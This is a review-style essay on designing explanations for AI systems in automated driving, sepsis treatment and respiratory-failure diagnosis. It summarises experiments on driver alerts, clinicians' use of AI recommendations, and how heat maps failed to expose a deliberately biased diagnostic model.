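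People drove most safely with the message they liked least, which told them both what the car was doing and why. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" on its own makes drivers think the car has taken charge, so they become passive and neglect the steering, which the car does not control. Adding the reason turns their attention back to the road. But the combined message also gives drivers two things to process in an emergency, and they could already hear and feel the braking because the simulator played a braking sound and pushed back on the pedal. Drivers may have rated the message lower because this was unpleasant, even though they steered better by the road-edge count. A little anxiety may even have kept them alert. The study did not measure workload or attention, so these explanations remain guesses.

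The wording may also have contributed. A voice speaking at 150 words a minute takes about two seconds to reach the word "obstacle" in the combined message. The researchers meant the alert to come about a second before the braking, so the car would already have been braking when the driver heard why. The study didn't test the message "Obstacle ahead, braking", which would give the same facts in less than half the time and put the reason first.

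Koo and colleagues recommend the combined message for critical situations and the reason alone when safety is not at stake. A designer would also have to consider that drivers may switch off a voice that annoys them and so lose any safety benefit from its messages.

### Judging the next stretch of road

When a car steers as well as brakes, the driver's main task is to judge whether it can handle what is coming. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, uses automated driving in a Tesla as an example of situation-awareness-oriented design, a method for turning a person's information needs into a display. In her earlier slides, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (2018), which also evaluate a Tesla, she lists what people have to ask before they rely on automation in a particular situation:

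- Is it working?
- Is it getting good data?
- Is it within its programmed envelope, meaning the conditions it can handle?
- Will its actions meet my goals?

Suppose a car is two kilometres from roadworks, where temporary yellow lines cross the old white ones. The driver needs to know whether lane-keeping is on, whether the cameras can see the lines, whether the software can follow temporary lines, and whether the car will move left with the traffic or continue straight on. Knowing this, the driver could take the wheel well before the lines cross.

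A screen that looks informative can still leave most of this out. *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (Zhou, Luo and Kaner, 2025) describes the simplest head-up displays on the Chinese market, which show mainly the lane lines and the driver's own car. The driver can see that the system is on and has found the lane, but learns nothing about the roadworks, because the display shows only the present and none of the system's limits. Under Endsley's principles, the display would show those limits, which she calls boundary conditions, as prominently as the current mode, and would also show what the car will do next.

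Tesla drivers also seem to understand the system's limits least. Salehi and colleagues (2025) found that most drivers' early mental models of Tesla's Autopilot matched the system but had gaps about its limitations, specifically in city driving. They recommend training, which can teach drivers that city junctions are difficult for the system, but only a display can show them when it has lost the lane at a particular junction.

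### When the car fails without a warning

The hardest case for a monitoring driver is a silent failure, in which the car misses a hazard and so raises no alarm. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested windscreen displays for this case with 48 drivers in a moving simulator. The displays overlaid graphics on the road. One version showed labelled boxes around the objects the car had detected, another showed the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and a third showed both. A control group saw neither.

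Each driver faced six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as a parked car pulling out, and in the other three it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, the planned path ran through it, or both. The driver had to notice this and brake or steer.

The drivers succeeded in about 85 per cent of the events, with 1.1 seconds to spare on average. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on this success rate, but with only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement.

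Drivers who saw only boxes around detected objects rated their own situation awareness higher than did the control group or drivers who saw both the boxes and the car's planned path. Those who saw the planned path, with or without boxes, reported more trust in the car. Wang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which the displays raise awareness and awareness leads to successful take-overs, and the results supported this for all three displays.

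The awareness ratings are a weak link in this chain because drivers gave them after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over in time. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian will probably report having been aware of the situation, so success may have raised the ratings as much as awareness helped drivers succeed. Freezing the simulation before the hazard arrived and asking drivers what the car had missed would have avoided this problem.

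The trust ratings are a reason to be careful about showing drivers the car's planned path. Drivers gave these ratings after the car had failed, yet those who had seen the path still rated their trust 15 to 21 points higher than the control group did. The average across all drivers was 46. A smooth green line may make a car look competent even when the line leads into an obstacle. By the definition of calibrated trust, this increase counts against the display unless drivers also became better at noticing failures, which the experiment did not establish.

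The driver has to notice that a box is missing, as with the storm symbol and the green circle. Showing the boxes on the windscreen makes this easier, because the driver should already be looking at the pedestrian who lacks one.

More graphics do not necessarily help. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display overloaded drivers. Zhou and colleagues compared three head-up displays with 18 young drivers. The drivers looked most often at the one that drew all the surrounding traffic, and each look took time away from watching the traffic itself. They also took over more slowly with this display than with graphics overlaid on the road. The paper reports this difference as significant, but its p-value of 0.09 misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

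### Taking over on request

A driver who has been reading has almost no awareness of the road when the car issues a request to take over. An explanation then competes for the attention the driver needs to look up, find the hazard and check the next lane. Experiments on these requests often report reaction time, but a driver can take the wheel quickly and still swerve into another car. Measures of take-over quality cover what happens afterwards, such as how hard the driver brakes and how much room they leave.

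In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) showed 45 people videos from a driver's viewpoint and tested two kinds of take-over cue. An informative cue indicated whether they would have to change lane or change speed, while a generic cue only signalled that they should get ready. A symbol then showed the exact manoeuvre, and they pressed a button to carry it out.

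People responded in 585 milliseconds on average after the informative cue and 628 after the generic one. At 80 kilometres an hour, a car travels about one metre in the time saved. In half the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, a task meant to simulate a phone ringing during a take-over. This interruption reduced the informative cue's advantage from 50 milliseconds to 37.

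The benefit was largest at the start of the experiment, before people had practised, which is encouraging because real drivers get little practice at emergency take-overs. The informative cue did not significantly reduce errors, but people made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of trials with either cue, so there was little room for improvement. Because people responded by pressing a button, the experiment also could not measure how well they would carry out the action. The experiment supports naming the action in the request, provided the car knows which action is right. If the car has misjudged the hazard, a driver who is already prepared to change lane may be slower to see that the next lane is full. Berger and colleagues did not include wrong cues, so they did not test this.

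Information about the system's reliability has helped drivers less with take-overs. Chen, Chen and Bisantz (2023) gave 40 drivers in a simulator extra information about situations in which the automation was less reliable. The information helped them process what they saw but did not change whether or when they took over.

The right content may also depend on the driver's experience. *The Impact of Autonomous Driving Takeover Assistance Information Design* recommends that displays for experienced drivers concentrate on what is around the car and what it means, and that displays for drivers with little experience have a different emphasis. An experienced driver who sees a stopped lorry and a free lane probably doesn't need to be told to move over.

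There is reasonable evidence that some content speeds up a driver's response, but these experiments barely tested whether it makes the manoeuvre safer, which is the most important outcome. Wang and colleagues recorded whether and when drivers intervened but did not analyse how they drove afterwards, and Berger's participants did not drive at all.

### Passengers who cannot intervene

A passenger makes no driving decisions, but an explanation can still help them judge whether to stay calm and whether to use the car again.

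Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022), in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, based explanations on the three levels of situation awareness. The explanations were meant for drivers, but the 340 online participants watched videos and could not intervene, so the results apply best to passengers. In six scenes the car did something puzzling, such as stopping abruptly for no visible reason. The perception message for that scene was "Running pedestrian detected". The comprehension version added that the pedestrian intended to cross the street, and the projection version also included "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian". Some participants read the messages, others both read and heard them, and a control group received none.

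| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness, from questions during a pause in the video | Higher with any explanation than with none, with no significant difference between the three levels. Slightly higher with text and voice than with text alone |
| Trust | Highest with comprehension, and significantly above perception, projection and no explanation |
| Mental workload | Higher with comprehension than with perception or no explanation, mainly for text alone |
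| Satisfaction | With text alone, lower for projection than for the other levels. For projection, higher with text and voice than with text alone |

The result for spoken messages fits Wickens's model of separate capacities for seeing and hearing, since adding a voice raised satisfaction when there was most to take in. The workload result is harder to explain, because the projection version contained everything in the comprehension version and more, yet people reported no more workload with it than with no explanation. Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that people who received the comprehension version were actively interpreting the scene, and that the low ratings at the other levels may be due to the design of the experiment, in which each person rated workload only once, after all six videos.

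The level of explanation also had a small effect on trust, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation. The researchers think the projection message added little because people could already foresee the danger once they knew that the pedestrian meant to cross. The wording may also have been a problem. Projection messages were meant to tell people what would happen if the car did not act, but "90% risk of hitting a pedestrian" leaves out that condition. A passenger could easily take it as a forecast of what the car was about to do, which would be frightening for someone unable to brake.

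Passengers may not want continuous explanations. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, cite a study on real roads in which people preferred explanations in critical and risky moments to continuous ones. They also tested whether LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, could answer passengers' questions about five traffic scenes. It answered ordinary questions correctly but failed on questions with a false premise, such as why the car was turning left during a right turn.

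A newer model might well correct the passenger. But LLaVA worked only from a picture and a question, with no access to a car's planning software. It could give a plausible reason for a turn, such as a green light, but could not check whether that was why the car turned. When a passenger asks because the car has behaved oddly, the true reason is likely to be unusual, but the model would still give the most plausible one.

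### Can the reasons wait?

The National Academies committee and Endsley both see explanations mainly as a way to build mental models, and real-time displays as a way to support awareness during the task. Taken strictly, this would mean that a car should explain its actions only before or after the drive.

Some evidence supports explaining a take-over request after the driver has taken over. Avetisyan and colleagues describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2018) in which drivers learned the cause of the request only at that point. Their understanding of the system improved, and their trust and acceptance did not fall. A driver who learns that low sun blinded the camera can watch for low sun next time, and the explanation takes none of the driver's attention during the emergency.

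Delaying an explanation has drawbacks, however. Avetisyan and colleagues also cite two studies in which explanations given before the car acted produced more trust than explanations given afterwards. Trust is different from safety, but in Koo's experiment, drivers who were told during an emergency both what the car was doing and why also stayed on the road better than those who were told only what it was doing.

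The disagreement comes partly from what counts as a reason. "Obstacle ahead" explains why the car is braking and describes something on the road that the driver can check by looking up. "The camera's confidence in the lane markings fell below its threshold" is also a reason, but it describes the software, and a driver with seven seconds can only respond by taking over, which the car has already requested. A few words about a hazard can help during an emergency, but an account of how the system reached its decision can wait until afterward.

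Most of a drive is not an emergency, so the driver often has time to use an explanation. When a car approaches roadworks at 100 kilometres an hour, for example, the driver may have more than a minute to learn that the car could lose track of the lane there because the lane markings cross. Knowing the reason then helps them decide to take over early. The same explanation would be far less useful in a briefing before the trip or a report after it. To test how far this holds, researchers would have to give drivers the same reason before the trip, a minute ahead, when the car asks them to take over, and afterwards, then compare how well they handle that take-over and the next one.

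## Treating sepsis with an AI recommendation

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within hours of the first symptoms, so clinicians often have to act before they are sure of the diagnosis. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, note that a blood culture, which looks for microbes in the blood, takes at least eight hours. In the meantime, the clinician forms hypotheses, orders faster tests and revises the hypotheses when the results arrive. At each point the clinician can treat the patient, gather more information, or wait to see how the illness develops.

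The right treatment is also uncertain. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways to manage a patient's circulation. Intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs such as norepinephrine, both raise low blood pressure, and diuretics may later remove the excess fluid. Excess fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and researchers do not know whether it is better to start vasopressors early or try fluids first. Heart failure or kidney injury makes the choice harder.

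### What a risk score leaves out

Suppose a 68-year-old woman with heart failure and a urinary infection arrives with low blood pressure. A program estimates her risk of sepsis at 72 per cent and lists heart rate, temperature and white blood cell count as the main contributors.

| The clinician's question | What would help to answer it | What the score and list provide |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sepsis? | Other possible causes, such as dehydration, and findings that would tell them apart | A probability and the readings that raised it |
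| Which test should I order, and can treatment wait for it? | How far the result could change the diagnosis, and how long it takes | Nothing |
| Should she have fluids, a vasopressor or both? | Likely benefit of each, and the risk to her heart and lungs | Nothing |
| When should I reassess her? | Her likely course over the next few hours | Nothing |

The clinician had probably noticed the fast heart rate and the fever already.

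Zhang and colleagues interviewed five physicians and a nurse who had used a widely adopted program of this kind, the Epic sepsis model. All six had come to ignore it. An emergency physician said that its alerts came three to four hours after clinicians had recognised the illness, sometimes when treatment was already under way, and hospital policy still required staff to respond to them. The program listed how much each factor contributed to the score, but the list was so deep in the interface that only one of the six knew about it. Another complaint was that the score did not help with "what we do next", and moving the list to the front screen would not have changed that.

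The model also had more basic problems. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, cites an independent validation in which the Epic model detected 33 per cent of sepsis cases and only 12 per cent of its alerts were correct. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers restricted it to data from before patients had received tests or treatment. Its scores may therefore have reflected what clinicians already suspected, as shown by what they ordered. A doctor given a faithful explanation of such a score could learn only that the patient was rated at risk because the doctor had ordered tests for sepsis.

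### Accepting part of a recommendation

A program that recommends a treatment bears more directly on the clinician's decision. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 2023) studied how 24 intensive-care clinicians used one. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior group, and the rest were physicians in specialist training or advanced practice providers.

The program was a version of the AI Clinician, a model by Komorowski and colleagues that learns from the records of past patients. Sivaraman's team trained it on 18,143 patients with sepsis. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour steps and assigns each step to one of 750 groups of similar patient states. For every state it considers 25 treatments, which combine five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. Using reinforcement learning, a method that learns from the rewards that follow a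 sequence of actions, it estimates a value Q(s, a) for giving treatment a in state s. Survival earns a reward and death a penalty. The model recommends the treatment with the highest value:

a*(s) = argmax Q(s, a)

Nobody had tested the model on patients under treatment, and critics had argued that the way its developers evaluated it on old records could be biased.

Each clinician decided on treatment for four real patients from an anonymised database, thinking aloud throughout. They could see the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and earlier treatments. For each patient, they saw a different version of the interface:

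| Version | What it added to the patient's data |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing |
| Text only | The recommended doses of fluid and vasopressor |
| Feature explanation | The recommendation, and the five measurements that contributed most to the model's grouping of the patient |
| Alternative treatments | The recommendation, and five treatments ranked by estimated value, with how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients |

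The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature explanation than with text alone, and reported that it increased their confidence more, by 1.08 points. Showing alternative treatments did not score significantly higher than text alone on either question. When clinicians rated their confidence in each decision directly, their ratings did not differ significantly across the four versions. They found cases harder with the alternative treatments than with no AI, perhaps because the chart gave them more options to think about. Everyone saw the versions in the same order, so some of these differences may come from growing familiarity with the program.

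Explanations had little visible effect on what the clinicians chose. For both fluids and vasopressors, they could start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. Both choices matched the AI's recommendation about 42 per cent of the time, whichever version they saw, compared with 33 per cent when they had not seen the recommendation. That difference was not statistically significant. For two of the four patients, the AI recommended what most of the attending physicians chose without it, so a matching choice was not necessarily due to the recommendation.

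The recordings explain more. Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the recommendations:

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and rejected, adjusted or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They accepted all of it or none |
| Trust | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

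In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, the negotiators agreed with its advice on fluids or vasopressors but not both. One clinician was about to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluids and decided to give some as well. Another agreed that a vasopressor was reasonable but would start with fluids and add the drug within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. The negotiators rated the AI's usefulness 4.6 out of 7 on average, and the other clinicians rated it 2.8. Seniority did not seem to explain who negotiated.

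The form could not record a change of dose, so the 42 per cent may understate the AI's influence. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a study in a simulated intensive-care unit, physicians prescribed actual doses and changed them in 105 of 228 trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. Their starting doses varied widely even though they all had the same information about each patient.

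### A reason for each part

A clinician who accepts the fluids and delays the vasopressor needs a separate reason for each. The feature explanation gave neither, because it showed why the model had put the patient in a particular group but not why that group should receive a particular treatment. One clinician asked why a low level of urea nitrogen, a waste product in the blood, would be a reason to start fluids and not vasopressors. The clinician found no answer and so rejected the recommendation.

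The model's own values could supply better reasons. Suppose it gives these invented values for the woman with the urinary infection:

| | No vasopressor now | Vasopressor now |
|---|---|---|
| No fluid now | 50 | 55 |
| Fluid now | 62 | 64 |

The model recommends both treatments because that plan has the highest value, 64. Removing the fluid would lower the value by 9 points, while removing the vasopressor would lower it by only 2. These are contrastive explanations, like those for the ship's manoeuvre, but here the foil is the recommended plan without one of its treatments. They show the clinician that the model scores the plan much higher with the fluid than without it, but almost the same with or without the vasopressor.

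Q(s, a) assumes that the patient receives the model's preferred treatment from the next step onwards, so the 62 is the value of a plan to give fluid now and reconsider the vasopressor in four hours. Several clinicians wanted to reassess an unstable patient much sooner, and the model cannot evaluate such a plan. The values also do not show that one treatment causes a better outcome than another. If clinicians in the past gave vasopressors mainly to sicker patients, vasopressors may look worse than they are.

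A recommended dose needs its own justification. The middle level of fluid in the model was 75 millilitres over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". A common guideline is about 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, or 2.1 litres for a 70-kilogram patient. The model's doses were low because its developers had divided past doses into five groups of similar size, and most four-hour steps in the records involved little fluid. An honest explanation of the 75 millilitres would have given the clinician reason to disregard it. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest recommending only the general strategy, such as fluids without vasopressors, unless the exact dose is known to affect survival. They also suggest comparing treatments given together with the same treatments given in sequence.

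They did not test these ideas, and without an agreed right answer for each patient, they could not tell whether negotiating led to better care. A later experiment by Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, did measure the quality of decisions. The researchers first checked an AI system's recommendations against the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the original clinicians' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 US critical-care physicians six complex decisions each, with one of three types of advice.

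Physicians who received simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 31.8 per cent if they had always followed the advice. The researchers think that weak advice prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment, then adapt and improve it. This supports negotiation as a way of using imperfect advice, although the result does not show that the physicians did better than they would have done alone. Physicians who received less prescriptive advice chose the optimal treatment only 42.9 per cent of the time. Designers should therefore be cautious about replacing a recommendation with looser information, even if clinicians say they would prefer to make up their own minds.

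### Suggesting the next test

In the 2023 study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would collect more information at the bedside. When they disagreed with the AI about fluids, for example, they might raise the patient's legs to see how the circulation responded, or use ultrasound. The AI did not have the results of either test. An explanation that named the missing information could have shown them which check was most likely to settle the disagreement.

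Zhang and colleagues built a prototype called SepsisLab that helps clinicians decide which laboratory tests to order. It shows the patient's sepsis risk so far and a projection for the next four hours, with a shaded band for uncertainty. It also lists the five missing tests that would narrow the band most. A clinician can click on one or more of these tests to see how the projection might change before ordering them.

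The program treats each missing result as a random value from a normal distribution. It fills in the gaps many times, runs the prediction model each time and takes the standard deviation of the predictions as its uncertainty, U. To judge a test i, it draws 500 possible results for that test. For each result k, it fills in the other gaps again and calculates the uncertainty that remains, U(i,k). The average is

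U(i) = (1/500) Σ U(i,k)

and the program recommends the test with the largest reduction, U − U(i).

Suppose the uncertainty about the woman's risk is 20 percentage points. The table gives invented values for three tests. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

| Test | Expected uncertainty after the result | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 8 | 12 |
| White blood cell count | 15 | 5 |
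| Creatinine, a measure of kidney function | 18 | 2 |

The program would put lactate first. In a test on past records, the model had an AUC of 0.79 without any laboratory results. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. With the 9.6 per cent of results that the program chose, the AUC rose to 0.89, close to the 0.90 it reached with all of them.

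The test that most reduces the model's uncertainty is not always the most useful to the clinician. If the clinician would give antibiotics at any risk above 30 per cent, and the woman's risk is almost certainly between 50 and 90 per cent, the lactate result will not change that decision. A better list would favour tests that could move the patient's estimated risk across a treatment threshold, and would account for how long each test takes. The method also assumes missing results follow one general pattern, but clinicians order lactate when they are worried about a patient, so patients without a result may differ from those with one.

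The same six clinicians who had criticised the Epic model tried SepsisLab on ten past patients, half of whom had developed sepsis. All six liked the projection and the suggested tests, and said they would use the suggestions. One said they would order whatever laboratory tests the model needed. That is encouraging for uptake, but it would be a poor habit if the model suggested too many tests. Two clinicians talked about seeing the patient's risk eight or ten hours ahead, although the model predicts only four hours ahead. They may have been speaking loosely or misread the graph. One clinician also warned against showing too much at once.

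These are opinions about a prototype from people whose complaints had shaped it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether the suggestions changed which tests clinicians ordered, how soon they treated patients or whether they were right.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a program called AICare with 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed between visits, which factors matter most and how the patient compares with others. It also uses a language model to write a short recommendation. With AICare, the clinicians reported significantly less mental workload and more confidence in their diagnoses, but they were about as accurate as without it. This is a mixed result, because a more confident clinician may be less inclined to order another test. Senior clinicians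 explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the AI, while junior ones used the program more to structure their analysis. They too wanted it to suggest specific follow-up tests.

### Naming what would change the decision

Language models can write fluent reasons for a medical decision, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that determined it. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a program designed to prevent this. VERDICT assesses whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial, which is a slower and more rule-bound task than treating sepsis, but missing information causes similar problems in both.

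VERDICT uses a language model to turn the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical conditions. It marks each condition as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. A solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true together, then makes the decision and finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse it. The language model then puts the result into plain words without altering the decision.

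A hypothetical sepsis trial admits adults whose lactate is above 2 millimoles per litre. The 68-year-old woman meets the age limit but has no lactate result. VERDICT would classify her as eligible on the assumption that her lactate is above 2, and list the test as something to confirm. If the result were 1.5, the decision would change to "ineligible", and the rationale would list lactate as the condition that would reverse it. The clinician learns which test to order and how the result would affect her eligibility. The lactate threshold is a rule for entering the trial, not a goal for her treatment.

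The researchers tested whether the stated reasons determine a decision by editing records so that the reasons for rejecting a patient no longer applied, then running each program again. Programs that relied on a language model alone changed their decision in 27 to 65 per cent of cases, and VERDICT did so in 84 per cent. The comparison is rough, because a clinician who checked a sample of the edited records judged only 7 of the 15 VERDICT records to be valid.

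One clinician also compared VERDICT's rationales with those of two language-model programs, without knowing which program had written which.

| Compared with | Preferred VERDICT | No preference | Preferred the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSPM, an earlier published method | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| LLMMatch, the researchers' own language-model program | 11 | 2 | 3 |

VERDICT averaged 5.00 out of 5 for "actionability", compared with 3.12 for ZSPM. The researchers defined actionability as identifying unresolved information and conditions that would change the decision. VERDICT always lists both, so it had a built-in advantage.

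The clinician also did not reliably prefer the rationale for the correct decision. In four of the sampled cases, ZSPM's decision matched the reference answer and VERDICT's did not. The clinician preferred VERDICT's rationale in three of them and had no preference in the fourth. A panel of language-model judges produced the reference answers, so some may have been wrong, but a clear and well-organised rationale can evidently appeal to an expert even when it supports the wrong decision. The researchers warn that a formal trace may attract more trust than it deserves, since the language model can still misread the record.

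Listing the missing information at least shows how little a decision may rest on. VERDICT marked one 65-year-old man with a blood clot in his lungs as eligible because he was over 18, and listed all the other criteria as not covered by his record. A clinician would have to read that list, not just the verdict, to know that the screening had barely begun.

In a larger study of this kind of content, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 250 physicians to write treatment strategies for difficult cases. They worked unaided, with a reference search tool, or with an AI system that set out alternative treatments, the unknowns that could change the plan, and what to do after each possible finding. Scored from 0 to 100 against an expert panel's list of requirements for each case, the strategies averaged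 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with the search tool and 66.3 with the AI system.

The search tool and the AI system used the same knowledge base, so the five-point difference probably reflects how the system organised the information. The difference is stronger evidence than a rating of usefulness because it is based on what the physicians wrote. But they wrote their plans outside normal care, and a fuller plan does not necessarily lead to better treatment.

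### From an alert to treatment

Hospitals have more evidence about sepsis alerts than about explanations. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports on the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which produced 31,591 alerts over two years at five US hospitals. Clinicians recorded an evaluation for 89 per cent of the alerts, 53 per cent within an hour and 73 per cent within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38 per cent of the alerts they evaluated. Most of these were therefore false alarms, but similar alert rules at other hospitals had been right less than 20 per cent of the time. After feedback from clinicians, the developers had also changed TREWS to raise an alert only after a sign of organ trouble, which staff could check.

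An evaluation shows that somebody looked at the alert, but not that the patient received treatment. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the main result for patients, which comes from a study by Adams and colleagues. The in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on a TREWS alert within three hours than when they did not. The comparison was not randomised. Staff may respond sooner to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat, and an overstretched ward may respond late and also have worse results for other reasons. Because the study compares faster and slower responses to the same system, it also cannot show whether anything TREWS displayed with the alert made a difference.

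There is randomised evidence that a machine-learning alert can speed up sepsis treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies, only three of which measured what happened in real care. One was a trial at a hospital in Thailand that randomised groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or standard care. In the alert group, 68 per cent of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60 per cent in the standard-care group.

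Faster treatment may not measurably improve survival. *The Ramathibodi early warning score as a sepsis screening tool* reports that 79.5 per cent of patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff used a warning score to screen for sepsis, compared with 61.4 per cent under standard care. Deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly, but with only 176 and 303 patients in the two groups, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction.

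## Diagnosing breathing failure with a misleading model

In acute respiratory failure, a patient's lungs can no longer take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, and a patient can have more than one. A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment, such as antibiotics for someone who needs diuretics. A diagnosis is easier to score against a reference answer than a sepsis treatment is, so researchers can test whether an explanation helps clinicians recognise bad advice.

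In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues ran such a test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They gave the clinicians advice from an AI model they had deliberately biased, and gave about half of the clinicians heat maps that should have exposed the bias.

### Three deliberate biases

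Each clinician worked through nine cases in an online survey. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and the clinician judged how likely each of the three conditions was to be a cause. The first two cases had no AI advice and served as the baseline. In the next six, an AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100. Three of these cases used a standard model and three used a biased one. In the last case, a hypothetical colleague gave the advice.

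trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes the biases:

| Condition | When the biased model always gave it a high score |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | The patient had a body mass index of 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
| COPD | The researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray |

Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the model scored the other two conditions normally. Real models can pick up similar shortcuts from their training data. For example, if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a model may learn to treat being female as a sign of lower risk.

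The 226 clinicians in the explanation group also saw a heat map on the X-ray whenever a score was above 50. The maps came from Grad-CAM, a method for neural networks that process images. Inside such a network, many detectors each respond to a different visual pattern. Grad-CAM calculates

map = max(0, Σ αₖ Aₖ)

Aₖ shows where on the image detector k responded, and αₖ is how strongly that response raises the score for the diagnosis. Taking the maximum with zero removes every region that counted against the diagnosis.

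Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0 per cent of their judgments. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Advice | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, scores only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, scores only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

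The heat maps did not reliably undo the harm. Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a small additional harm. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI. The extra gain from heat maps with the standard model is also uncertain, because the intervals with and without them overlap heavily.

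Average accuracy understates the effect of the bias because it covers all three conditions, and the model was biased on only one. If clinicians judged the other two as well as they did without AI, their accuracy on the third fell by about 34 points. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss with unexplained scores was in specificity, meaning that clinicians accepted more diagnoses of illnesses that patients did not have.

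On a ward, unlike in a web survey, a clinician can examine the patient again or ask a radiologist. The participants were also younger than clinicians in general. These limits make the size of the loss uncertain, but they do not explain why the heat maps made so little difference.

### Where the heat maps failed

To interpret a heat map correctly, a clinician has to know that it marks the regions that raised the model's score, which may not be where the disease is. The map also does not show what the model responded to in those regions. A bright patch over a lung could be a response to fluid, the edge of a rib or a marking on the film. The main results do not show how many participants understood this. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says that part of the problem is the need to understand what an explanation is communicating.

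Other research shows how easily people misread feature attributions, even simple ones. In *CoAX*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting what an AI model would decide about a case with five attributes, such as the alcohol and acidity of a wine. Some explanations gave signed scores, showing whether each attribute counted for or against the decision. Everyone who saw these added them up, roughly as intended. Other explanations showed only how much each attribute mattered, and people used these in several ways. One student decided a wine was "type 1" whenever vinegar taint had a higher importance score than alcohol, without considering how much of either the wine contained. Another stopped using the scores because they no longer made sense.

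Rawshan and colleagues then tested 335 people online and used a model of human memory and attention, also called CoAX, to infer how each person had reasoned. When shown unsigned scores, people ignored the explanation in 22 to 35 per cent of sessions, depending on the dataset. The researchers had excluded 165 people who failed a simple comprehension test, so misreading may be more common among untrained users. They suggest that heat maps that remove negative scores, as Grad-CAM does, may be harder to interpret for the same reason as unsigned scores. But this is an extrapolation from students and online workers reading small tables to clinicians reading X-rays.

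A clinician who reads the map correctly must also understand what it implies for the patient. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the model was "completely focused" on areas unrelated to the condition, and that the team expected participants to notice. In one example from the University of Michigan, the map for an elderly patient highlighted bone density outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient did not have.

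These clinicians surely knew that pneumonia affects the lungs, so they probably lacked knowledge about AI, not medicine. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent of the participants were unaware that models could be systematically biased. To use the map, a clinician had to notice that the bright area was bone, connect thin bone with old age, suspect that the model was using age as a shortcut, and disregard the pneumonia score while still considering the other two scores. Someone who has never heard of systematic bias is unlikely to suspect the shortcut.

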